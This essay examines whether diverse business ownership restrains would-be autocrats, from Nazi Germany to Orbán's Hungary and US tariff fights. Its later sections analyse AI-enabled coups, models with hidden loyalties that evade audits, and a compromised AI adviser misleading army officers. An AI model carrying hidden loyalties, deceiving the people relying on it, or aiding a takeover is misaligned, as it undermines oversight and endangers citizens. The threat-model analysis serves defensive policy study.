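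Owners in different industries behaved differently. In Ferguson and Voth's comparison of industries, 20 of 34 steel companies had connections to the Nazi Party, compared with 3 of 53 food companies. Connections were also more common among potential arms suppliers and firms in regions with a large Communist vote. This fits the idea that owners in a diverse economy want different things. But the food companies without connections did not stop the party from taking power, and perhaps few of them tried.

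The new government also treated some owners very differently from others. Investors were slow to see the danger to Jewish-owned companies. Their shares did only slightly worse than others until March, but including April and May, when the boycott of Jewish shops began, widens the gap to about 7%. The state also confiscated the property of Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate and early donor to Hitler, who broke with him and fled in 1939.

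### Owners who paid for protests

Dispersed private wealth seems to have helped bring down several post-Soviet governments. In *The Color of Money* (2010), the political scientist Scott Radnitz studies the protests after fraudulent elections in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. These countries had privatised much of their economies, which created business owners whose interests sometimes clashed with the rulers'. Some paid for the protests. Their open support also showed how widespread the discontent was, which encouraged others to abandon their governments.

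Petro Poroshenko, who had made his fortune in chocolate, backed Ukraine's opposition in 2004. His television channel covered its protests when the main channels favoured the government. Protesters could have marched without him, but fewer people would have known how many others were marching.

Radnitz contrasts these countries with Azerbaijan, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where he finds that the opposition was smaller and weaker because there was no independent business class. The comparison is useful because it includes countries where governments survived. But Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan also had large oil revenues, which could have helped keep their rulers in power whether or not business owners were independent.

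Junisbai (2012), in *Improbable but Potentially Pivotal Oppositions*, disputes the link between privatisation and political pluralism, and argues that whether capitalists turn against a ruler also depends on politics. Kazakhstan, for example, sold many state companies in the 1990s. Private wealth then produced an opposition movement, founded in 2001 by a group of businessmen and officials, but a determined president defeated it, and courts sent two of its leaders to prison in 2002.

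Owners who bring down a ruler may not want to limit the next one. Scott Radnitz has argued that the events in Kyrgyzstan in 2005 were more like a coup than a revolution, according to the entry *Scott Radnitz* in civilresistance.info's bibliography on protest movements. The new president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, soon concentrated power in his family, and another uprising removed him in 2010.

### Russia's many oligarchs

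Russia privatised on a huge scale, yet its business owners did not restrain Vladimir Putin. Guriev and Sonin cite an estimate that 22 business groups controlled 40% of the economy in 2003. If those groups were equal in size, they would have added about 0.007 to the Herfindahl index of ownership concentration, far below the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated.

Most of the biggest Russian fortunes came from oil, gas and metals, and depended on state licences, export permits or pipelines. Many Russians also thought that these owners had acquired their companies unfairly, so a president who attacked one could expect public approval. The index does not include either factor.

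Putin started with owners who controlled news media. In 2000, police arrested Vladimir Gusinsky, whose television channel NTV had criticised the government, and within a year the state gas company had taken over the channel. At a meeting in the summer of 2000, Putin signalled to other oligarchs that they could keep their property if they stayed out of politics.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, continued to fund opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003. The next year, the government sold Yukos's main oilfields to pay a tax bill, and a state oil company soon acquired them. Business associations asked for reassurance but organised no serious resistance. The other oligarchs could see that Khodorkovsky had broken the bargain, so they had reason to think they would be safe if they kept it.

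### How Turkey and Hungary remade their business classes

Elected leaders have achieved similar results without arresting many owners. They have used public contracts to create loyal owners and taxes to pressure the rest.

Turkey has a diverse economy that exports cars, clothes, appliances and food. In 2010, Erdoğan warned the main association of large companies, TÜSİAD, that those who stayed neutral in that year's constitutional referendum would be eliminated. The tax authorities had already fined the Doğan group about $2.5 billion after its newspapers reported on a corruption case that embarrassed the ruling party. The group later settled for much less. It sold two newspapers in 2011 and its other main outlets, including the daily *Hürriyet*, in 2018. Both times the buyer was the Demirören group, which was friendly to the government and financed the second purchase with a loan from a state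 bank.

Turkish companies could see that opposing the government was risky. In 2013, a hotel owned by the Koç family, Turkey's richest business dynasty, sheltered protesters from Gezi Park, and tax inspectors soon visited the family's energy companies. After the failed coup of 2016, the state took control of about a thousand companies whose owners it accused of links to the plotters. Owners could act together through TÜSİAD, a business association, but it gave the government an obvious target. In February 2025, two of its leaders criticised the arrests of opposition figures, and prosecutors charged them.

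Hungary's government relied more on rewards. The Indian Express' *What's next for Péter Magyar* reports a *Financial Times* finding that companies controlled by thirteen of prime minister Viktor Orbán's closest allies received €28 billion in state contracts between 2010 and 2025. Money.pl's *Oligarchowie Orbana chcą udobruchać nową władzę* (2026) reports that these allies won 14% of all the money awarded in public tenders, through 42 firms. A government can evidently create a loyal group of very rich owners with a fairly small part of its spending.

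The best-known of these owners is Orbán's childhood friend Lőrinc Mészáros. iDNES.cz's *Pád Orbána trápí oligarchy. Magyar slibuje zásah proti bohatým maďarským elitám*, citing Bloomberg, says that his construction company's yearly revenue grew from less than $1 million to more than $200 million in ten years. He also acquired interests in energy and banking. Orbán's son-in-law, István Tiborcz, started with EU-funded street-lighting contracts and moved into hotels, property, logistics and banking. Their expansion left the economy nominally no less diverse, but more industries now had an owner who needed the government to stay in power.

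Friendly owners also bought newspapers and broadcasters. In November 2018, they donated more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. Few independent owners would give away so many assets, which suggests these owners had held the outlets on the government's behalf.

Large foreign companies were freer to oppose the government but had little reason to. German carmakers in Hungary benefited from subsidies and a 9% corporate tax rate, and they could settle disputes with the government privately. Foreign supermarket chains fared worse, because the government imposed a special tax whose highest rate fell on the largest retailers. The two groups had no strong common interest in defending Hungarian courts.

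One very rich owner, Lajos Simicska, did fight back. He had managed the ruling party's finances, but in 2015 he fell out with Orbán and turned his newspaper and billboards against the government. His construction company stopped winning public contracts. After Orbán won again in 2018, Simicska closed the newspaper and sold most of his other businesses, which showed other Hungarian owners what they could lose by resisting alone.

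### Did business help to defeat Orbán?

In Hungary, business helped the opposition a little, mostly late in the 2026 election campaign. On 12 April, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a factsheet for democracy campaigners. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 36.7% and 52 seats. Turnout was 79%.

Some business owners backed Tisza openly only in the last few days before the vote. Mandiner's *Így soroltak be a nagyvállalkozók a Tisza mögé* (2026) describes two of them. György Wáberer, a transport magnate and one of Hungary's richest people, said the vote would decide whether the country belonged with the European Union or Russia. He later revealed he had given Tisza's campaign 100 million forints, a little over €250,000. Levente Balogh, who founded a mineral-water company, urged people to vote for Tisza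 even though his business had received 4.2 billion forints of state support under Orbán.

Mandiner leans towards Fidesz and had a reason to make Tisza look like a party of the rich, but the timing is consistent with other reports. According to Newsbeast's *Κατάρρευση αυτοκρατορίας*, Wáberer had sold the rest of his stake in his old transport company to Orbán's son-in-law, Tiborcz, in 2023, and he declared his support when Tisza was already ahead in the polls. Dániel Jellinek, a property investor who had also done business with Tiborcz, said he had stopped working with the government's associates in 2024.

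A few owners may have acted earlier. Mandiner's *Elmondta a tiszás nagyvállalkozó, miért támogatta közel százmillió forinttal Magyar Péteréket* (2026) says Károly Földi gave Tisza nearly 100 million forints, following Gábor Bojár and the fertiliser producer László Bige. Bige had avoided a direct answer when an interviewer asked whether he had helped pay for the campaign. He was scathing about billionaires who had backed Orbán until recently and now claimed they had always supported Tisza.

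Owners can have a financial reason to back the opposition only once it is likely to win. Suppose an owner who backs the opposition would gain 10 if it won and lose 50 in contracts and fines if it lost. Backing it would be worthwhile only if its chance of winning were above 83%. If every owner made the same calculation, none would back the opposition until it had become the clear favourite without their help.

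Voters and volunteers seem to have mattered much more to Tisza's rise than rich donors. Magyar had been a Fidesz insider until 2024, when he released a recording that implicated senior officials in a cover-up. Tisza won 30% of the vote in the European elections that June, almost two years before Wáberer and Balogh declared their support. Magyar then visited more than 700 towns and villages, and the party built a network of more than 2,500 local groups. *Breaking the Spell* gives most of the credit to this kind of organising. Business did supply some of the party's senior people. savageminds, in *Orbán Ousted In Hungary Landslide*, mentions former high-ranking figures from Shell and Vodafone.

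Orbán's defeat also means he had not completed an authoritarian takeover, even though some indices had recorded a breakdown of democracy years earlier. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral rules, won over much of the media and filled the courts with loyalists, but it still counted the votes and accepted the result. Owners could switch sides late because voters were still able to change the government.

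In May, Magyar announced that Tisza would return Wáberer's money because the party did not want ties to any "oligarch". He has promised to create an agency to recover state assets, which would review the past twenty years of privatisations and transfers of public property. According to iDNES.cz, the economist Péter Ákos Bod warns that this could shake the whole class of business owners who prospered through their closeness to Orbán. Money.pl reports that by October some of them were trying to placate the new government, and that Magyar had ruled out a deal.

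Anyone who replaces such a leader therefore faces a difficult choice. If the new government lets favoured owners keep everything, future leaders will find it easy to recruit more of them. If it takes everything, owners in other countries who have accepted similar favours will have a stronger reason to keep their own governments from losing an election.

### Singapore's secure property

Business owners can have good courts even where a change of government is unlikely, as in Singapore. The People's Action Party has governed there since 1959, and in the 2025 election it won 87 of the 97 elected seats with about 66% of the vote. Nobody seriously doubts that officials count the votes honestly, but the ruling party has had large advantages. Its leaders have won defamation suits that bankrupted opponents, and the law gives the government influence over who controls newspapers.

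Investors have nonetheless trusted Singapore's courts to enforce contracts and protect property. The government has good reason to keep that trust. Singapore is a small city with almost no natural resources, and it grew rich by attracting foreign companies that could easily have gone elsewhere. The government also owns large stakes in major companies through state investment funds, so it would lose money if investors stopped trusting the courts.

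Business owners there already have the rule of law for themselves, so they have had little reason to fund an opposition, and few have done so. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that wealthy owners will defend elections because they need courts.

An owner in a rich democracy should still be wary of supporting a takeover in the hope of a similar result. Singapore's ruling party did not overthrow an established, wealthy democracy, and few authoritarian governments have protected property so well for so long. The cautious owner in the earlier example would need to be more than 80% sure of similar treatment, and the record of authoritarian governments gives little reason for such confidence.

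### Who challenged the American tariffs?

Small importers led the legal challenge to the tariffs that Donald Trump imposed in 2025 under a law on economic emergencies. Five small businesses filed one case, including V.O.S. Selections, a family wine importer in New York. Learning Resources, an educational toy company in Illinois, filed another. A group of states also sued. None of the largest American retailers, carmakers or technology companies was among the original plaintiffs.

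Big companies had more money at stake but also more to fear. When a news report in April 2025 suggested that Amazon would show customers how much of each price came from tariffs, the White House called this a hostile and political act. Amazon said it had never approved the idea for its main site. Others could hope for special treatment. In August, Apple's chief executive stood beside Trump to announce another $100 billion of American investment, and Trump said companies building in the United States would avoid a planned tariff on chips.

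A large importer could also leave it to others to sue and risk the president's anger, because every importer would stop paying the tariffs if a court struck them down. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, did not sue but later filed a brief supporting the companies that had. In late November, the retailer Costco sued to protect its right to a refund, more than three weeks after several Supreme Court justices had sounded sceptical of the tariffs at a hearing.

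In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs. The administration stopped collecting tariffs under that law and announced a temporary tariff under a different one.

This case supports Friedman's argument that a cause needs only a few willing backers. Among many thousands of importers, a handful were prepared to sue, and a libertarian legal charity represented the wine importer and its fellow plaintiffs for free. But a few plaintiffs were enough only because the government obeyed the court. If it had refused, a wine importer and a toy company could have done little, and stopping the tariffs would have required action by the large companies that had stayed away. Most of the plaintiffs were also trying to save their businesses from a tax, so although their victory limited the president's power, it does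 not show that owners would take similar risks to protect an election.

### Law firms under pressure

Law firms responded to a more direct threat in opposite ways. In March and April 2025, Trump issued executive orders against several large firms that had employed or represented his opponents. The orders restricted the firms' lawyers from accessing federal buildings and officials, and threatened their clients' government contracts.

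The law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over the president's orders against them. Paul Weiss, also the target of an order, made a deal instead, and the president withdrew the order. Eight other firms made deals when he had issued no orders against them. Together the nine promised about $940 million in free legal work for causes that both they and the administration supported.

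Brad Karp, the head of Paul Weiss, told his colleagues that he had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but that some had tried to recruit its clients and lawyers. As in Weingast's model, the government could attack one firm while its rivals saw a chance to gain. More than 500 firms later signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the twenty firms with the highest revenue did.

All four firms that sued won in federal district court, where four different judges found the orders unconstitutional. The government appealed. The firms that made deals avoided immediate damage, but they gave the president a reason to think that threats worked. Nine of the country's richest firms chose not to challenge the orders, even though lawyers knew better than almost anyone how weak the orders were. A favourable ruling might have come too late if clients had already left.

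### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In early 2026, the US government had a dispute with Anthropic, a supplier whose AI models it badly wanted. The Defense Department used the models on classified networks and asked the company to allow any lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Defense officials replied that the law and the military's own rules should settle such questions, and that a private supplier should not have a veto.

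On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and defense secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to defense contractors as well as to the Defense Department. Anthropic sued in March.

Other technology companies were divided. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he opposed the designation. Microsoft, which sold Anthropic's models to its customers, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did retired military officers. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google also did so, signing as individuals and siding publicly with a competitor when most of their employers were unwilling to.

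A federal judge in California blocked the government's actions on 26 March and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered the case.

The dispute is an ambiguous example of owners defending democracy. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance may protect citizens from their government, but an elected government also has reason to object if a supplier can dictate how it uses an important technology. OpenAI's quick agreement matters to both concerns because, when several suppliers offer a similar product, none can easily dictate terms to the government, but the government can also replace one that refuses an abusive request.

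### What these cases cannot show

Most of these cases are well known because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often business owners protect democracy. If owners would clearly resist a takeover, a leader may never attempt one, leaving no event for historians to record.

Studying only attempted takeovers can understate how often business owners would resist, because leaders who expect resistance may never try. In an invented example, 100 elected leaders, each in a different country, would like to rule without limits. Eighty do nothing because they correctly expect business owners to resist. The other twenty try, and owners go along with fifteen of them. Owners gave in to 75% of the attempts, but they were ready to resist in 85 of the 100 countries. Nobody knows how many real leaders have been deterred by the fear that owners would resist.

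Business owners can also claim more credit than they deserve when democracy survives, as some seem to have done in Hungary. A donation in the last week of a campaign the opposition was already winning probably changed little.

The more systematic studies avoid only part of this problem. Radnitz includes countries where governments survived, but studies only six countries in total. Ferguson and Voth compare hundreds of firms, which makes it easier to rule out other explanations, but all the firms operated under the same government. Their evidence shows that investors expected firms to profit from Nazi connections, but not whether a more diverse German economy would have kept Hitler out of power.

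Economic diversity also changed at the same time as other conditions in these countries. Turkish and Hungarian owners became more dependent on the state as the courts weakened, so their silence was partly a result of democratic decline and possibly also a cause. To separate cause from result, a researcher would need to know how independent the owners were before the decline began and compare countries where leaders attempted similar takeovers. Rich democracies have had too few such attempts for that comparison.

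## Could a small group take over without owning the economy?

A small group might be able to take over without owning the economy if it controlled machines that could replace soldiers and officials. To seize a country, plotters have needed some people with weapons to obey them and the rest not to intervene, but they have never needed to own much of it. If obedient machines replaced the people they relied on, thousands of wealthy owners might be unable to stop a ruler who owned very little.

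Force could also become cheap. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's Forethought report on AI-enabled coups cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. Running 10,000 robots day and night would cost about $1.6 billion a year at $18 an hour and $88 million at $1, which many companies could afford. Today's robots can't do a soldier's job, so money is not yet the main obstacle.

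### Why coups depend on expectations

In *Seizing power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination problem among soldiers. Most officers want to avoid killing their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Singh rejects the idea that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

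Suppose an officer would lose 10 points by backing the losing side, and values standing by the elected government at 2 points. If *q* is the chance that the coup succeeds, resisting is worth 2 − 10*q* to him and joining is worth −10(1 − *q*). He will join if *q* is above 60%, even though he would prefer the coup to fail.

Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, often by seizing a broadcaster and announcing that the army already supports them. A minority can win this way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. Stronger forces can also lose. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, but they came to doubt that the troops would obey and called off their attack on parliament.

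The same logic protects rich democracies. Soldiers expect one another to respect the constitution, so a general who ordered a coup would expect no one to obey.

Singh concludes that officers' political beliefs have little effect on which side they take. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that beliefs clearly mattered elsewhere. When junior officers rebelled in Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals sympathised with them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Most soldiers considered the emperor divine, so nobody could expect others to defy him. Shared beliefs seem to matter partly because they help each officer predict what the rest will do, and respect for a constitution can have the same effect.

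Singh's evidence also has little direct bearing on rich democracies, where coups are very rare. According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of his book, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America had at least one coup attempt in the period he studied.

### What changes when nobody can refuse?

A machine acts on the instructions and priorities its developers gave it, regardless of who is likely to win, so a plotter who controls those instructions and priorities has fewer people to persuade. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 12%. If machines reduce the number of officers needed to three, that chance rises to 73%.

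Partial automation would also affect the remaining soldiers. If the officer in the earlier example knew that the army's drones would obey the plotters, he would think the coup more likely to succeed and might join it. He would be more likely to resist if he knew that the drones would refuse an illegal order.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group. The simplest is AI staff that are openly loyal to the head of an institution. This would be most dangerous in the armed forces, but it could also help with executive aggrandisement. Human officials can delay an improper order, leak it or resign. Officials are also scarce, so governments leave many of their legal powers unused. A leader with unlimited loyal AI staff could examine every opponent's tax returns and ignore those of allies, without changing any laws.

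An AI system might also appear to serve the army while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that developed it. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built models with hidden loyalties and found that outside tests detected few of them, while checks on the training data worked much better.

The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI also took over AI development, a company's leaders would need fewer employees, and fewer people would know what its best systems could do.

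All three dangers depend on AI much more capable than today's. The loyalties of such systems, open or hidden, also matter little until governments and armies give them important work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not enough to establish a catastrophe, and that a convincing account must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Davidson and his colleagues offer the explanation that people today can correct an abuse of power by refusing to take part in it, but machines doing the same work would not refuse.

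### A president and a company face different obstacles

A head of government already commands the state and can openly seek military robots that are loyal to him. Davidson imagines an American president who argues, during a crisis with China, that such robots should be under the commander-in-chief's control, as earlier weapons were. Davidson thinks existing law might allow this, although it would defeat the Constitution's purpose of limiting one person's control over the armed forces. The president would not need brilliant strategic advice from AI. He might not need much violence either, because he could start ignoring the courts once everyone knew the robots would clear protesters from the streets if ordered to.

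But opponents could see this coming. Congress could refuse to pay for the robots, judges could rule on who may command them, and voters could remove the president before the army had enough robots to enable a takeover. The outcome would depend on an ordinary political struggle years before any coup.

A company, by contrast, already has exclusive access to its own best AI but no lawful authority over soldiers or the public, so it would have to conceal any loyalty it built in. It would have to hide that loyalty for years, because someone could later test an old copy of the model with better methods. The company would also need control over many weapons it had not made. Armies use hundreds of different systems, and Davidson is unsure whether even very capable AI could keep all of them secretly under one company's control while the army was looking for foreign sabotage.

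The company's leaders would also have reason to be cautious because an AI system that could deceive the army for them might be deceiving them too. Davidson replies that a company willing to sell the system widely would already have accepted most of this risk. But he concedes that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate to spread it through the armed forces, which a coup would probably require.

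Arms manufacturers have long made weapons powerful enough to overthrow a government, but Davidson knows of none that has tried. He attributes this to the weapons needing soldiers to operate them and to each army having several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and having several suppliers would no longer protect a government if one company's AI designed or controlled most of the weapons.

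A private force can also fail because nobody joins it. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary company Wagner sent thousands of armed men towards Moscow. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the march within a day, after the regular army did not join him.

A company might instead build its own force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its employees with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the company switches the factories to making weapons. This plan does require owning a large part of the economy, or at least of its industry. It would be much harder in a country where the factories belonged to hundreds of other firms and the company had to buy parts from them. Economic diversity therefore protects better against a company than against a president, who can use public money and an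 existing army.

### What a diverse economy still contributes

Independent media can stop plotters from making a coup look certain to succeed. During Turkey's attempted coup in July 2016, rebel soldiers seized a major television station and announced that they had taken power. President Erdoğan then spoke to the country by video call on CNN Türk, a private channel. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach argues that in a modern country with so many channels, plotters can hardly hope to control what everyone believes.

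The Doğan group still owned CNN Türk at the time. Its owners had good reason to dislike Erdoğan after the tax fines, but their channel helped his elected government survive. They sold their media in 2018, so an independent broadcaster of that size would be harder to find if a future government staged a coup of its own.

The example also shows the limits of media and private funding. They help people act together and learn what others think, which matters if the outcome depends on people. Turkish crowds succeeded partly because many soldiers gave up when they saw that the country was against them, but a machine unaffected by public opinion would keep going.

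Supply chains also offer protection, because armed robots would need chips, batteries, motors and spare parts from many firms, some in other countries. A company that secretly built a large force would have to place orders that suppliers might notice and report. A president would have less need for secrecy, since governments regularly buy weapons.

Suppliers could also stop deliveries after a coup, but this would work slowly, and a coup can be over in days. If a tenth of the remaining machines failed each month and nobody could repair them, more than half would still work after six months. But the threat of losing supplies might deter a ruler who expected to need the machines for years, if foreign suppliers were willing to give up the sales.

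To hold power, rulers have also needed people outside the army to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. Although the officers had the weapons, they could not make the country function. Very capable AI might let a ruler replace the people who would not cooperate, although running thousands of unfamiliar businesses would be harder than dispersing protesters.

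Rival AI suppliers may be a diverse economy's most useful protection against a takeover. They could give parliament, the courts and newspapers tools comparable to the president's, and they could test one another's systems for hidden loyalties. This would work only if the rivals had nearly equal technology and the law gave them enough access to one another's systems to test them.

### When every industry uses the same AI

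A single AI supplier that served every industry could weaken all of these protections at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which connect a firm's software to a supplier's model. The figure covers only one way of using AI, and three competing suppliers are much safer than one, but a fault in one of these services could still affect many firms in unrelated industries at the same time.

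The danger is greatest if people use the same system to decide whether to resist. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on one AI adviser. The plotters gain control of it and use it to tell every officer that the coup has wide support. The officers then all rely on the same false information to guess what the others will do. Newspaper editors, bankers and judges could face the same problem if they all relied on one system.

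Buying from several suppliers is an obvious precaution, but it can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty that a plotter could use:

| Who supplies the army's AI | What the plotter needs | Chance that the plotter has it |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | That supplier's systems | 5% |
| Three independent suppliers | Systems from at least two | 0.7% |
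| Three independent suppliers, with systems that do nothing in a crisis | Systems from at least one | 14% |
| Three contractors that all use one developer's model | That model | 5% |

An army that buys its AI systems from three suppliers is much safer than one that relies on a single supplier, provided the uncompromised systems would resist a coup. If they would stand by, as most soldiers do in Davidson's example of a minority coup, having three suppliers is more dangerous because the plotter has three chances to find a compromised one. If the contractors all use the same underlying model, the army gains almost nothing by dividing the contracts. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend that the AI itself come from several developers.

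They also advise governments against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary. One project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, and would end the race between companies to release models before they are safe. But there might be nobody outside it who understands its systems well enough to check them, and the whole government would depend on the people running the project.

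### How strong are the other safeguards?

Armies may be slow to automate because they test new weapons carefully and officers have good reasons to distrust machines that might attack the wrong target. No rich democracy has come close to replacing its soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues expect competition between countries to overcome some of this caution, particularly if AI speeds up weapons research. A coup also wouldn't require a fully automated army. Slow adoption would help a democracy only if it used the extra time to make rules.

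Rival developers are another safeguard, because a group can't have exclusive access to powerful AI if several others have something similar. Open models are perhaps six months behind the leaders now. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that even a small lead could widen if growth became faster than exponential. With exponential growth, a country that stays one year ahead of another keeps the same proportional lead. Suppose instead that each country's output follows:

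*Y* = 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*)

Here *t* is how far the country has moved along the curve, in years, and output grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*. When the leader is four years from *T*, its output is 1.25 times that of a country one year behind. The ratio rises to 2 when the leader is one year from *T*, and to 11 when it is a tenth of a year away. Real growth would run into shortages of energy, materials or chips long before *T*, and followers could copy the leader. Still, a six-month gap that seems harmless today might become dangerous later.

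The most ambitious proposal is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This training would restore some of the protection that a soldier's conscience provides, perhaps more reliably. But a system would need to determine what the law required. If the president and the supreme court each claimed that the other had acted illegally, it would have to choose which to obey. A system that refused orders too readily could fail in a war, while one that deferred too much to its commanders could accept a false legal argument, perhaps one written by another AI.

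Other proposals demand less judgement from machines:

- Divide command of autonomous weapons among many officers, so that nobody can direct enough of them to take over.
- Require several officials to approve large operations, and let a court veto unlawful ones.
- Forbid the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.
- Fit the weapons with a remote off-switch that works even if the AI does not cooperate.

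A determined president could try to remove any of these safeguards. Davidson and his colleagues think they would still help, because many leaders would seize power only if it were easy. They also argue that powerful people should agree on safeguards before anyone knows who will be able to take over. Wealthy owners are among those people, and they could do more by lobbying for divided military command while soldiers are still human than by funding an opposition after a coup.

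### What the Anthropic dispute has revealed

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is some early evidence on these safeguards. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, Anthropic's model Claude was so deeply embedded in military systems that the department kept using it in its bombing campaign in Iran after deciding to replace it. An army can evidently come to depend on an AI supplier quickly, even when others are available.

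The courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the government's response. In August, the judge in California struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also blocked the government-wide ban. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

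In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

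Davidson and his colleagues had hoped contracts would restrain governments, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. But the dispute shows that it can punish the supplier and turn to a competitor instead. The appeals court's reasoning could also make it harder to sell the army a system that refuses illegal orders, because such a system might also stop during an operation. The cases differ, though, since Anthropic was restricting uses that the government considered lawful, and it objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought current AI too unreliable.

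Most of the protection that exists today comes from people, and most of what might replace it is still a proposal:

| Safeguard | What exists now | What is still a forecast or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Slow military adoption | Armies still depend on soldiers | Caution will survive an arms race |
| Rival developers | Several companies have similar models | No company will gain a large lead |
| Several suppliers | The American government can choose among AI companies | Armies will avoid relying on one developer's model |
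| Refusal of illegal orders | Human soldiers can refuse | AI systems will refuse reliably |
| Limits set by suppliers | Anthropic refused two uses, and the government blacklisted it | Governments will accept such limits |

### Why the order of automation matters

If a country automated its army while its economy still needed workers, a small group could seize power more easily but would then depend on the people it ruled. Teachers, engineers and lorry drivers could strike, and the government would need their taxes. Such a regime would resemble many of today's dictatorships, some of which have lasted for decades. Workers might use their leverage to win better treatment without bringing back elections.

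If a country automated its economy before its military, citizens would lose the power to strike, but soldiers could still refuse to support a coup. Many soldiers would have parents and friends who lived on government payments, and might not want to end the elections that protected those payments. But soldiers would also be among the few people whose work the state still needed, and could use this to demand privileges or take power themselves.

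A human army might also offer less protection in a country full of civilian robots. Even if thousands of firms owned the country's delivery and construction robots, a single company that controlled the software might be able to direct more machines than the army had soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues want governments to judge factories and robots by what they could be used for, whatever their intended purpose.

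AI companies could automate their own research before the army or most of the economy is automated. The employees who might have noticed that an AI system was secretly loyal to a small group would then be gone before the army bought it. Inspecting only the finished weapons might come too late, so outside checks on the companies would have to begin while people still did much of the research.

A democracy could automate its hospitals and factories long before its army, and keep people in the most sensitive jobs at AI companies. This would be harder if a hostile country had already automated its own forces.
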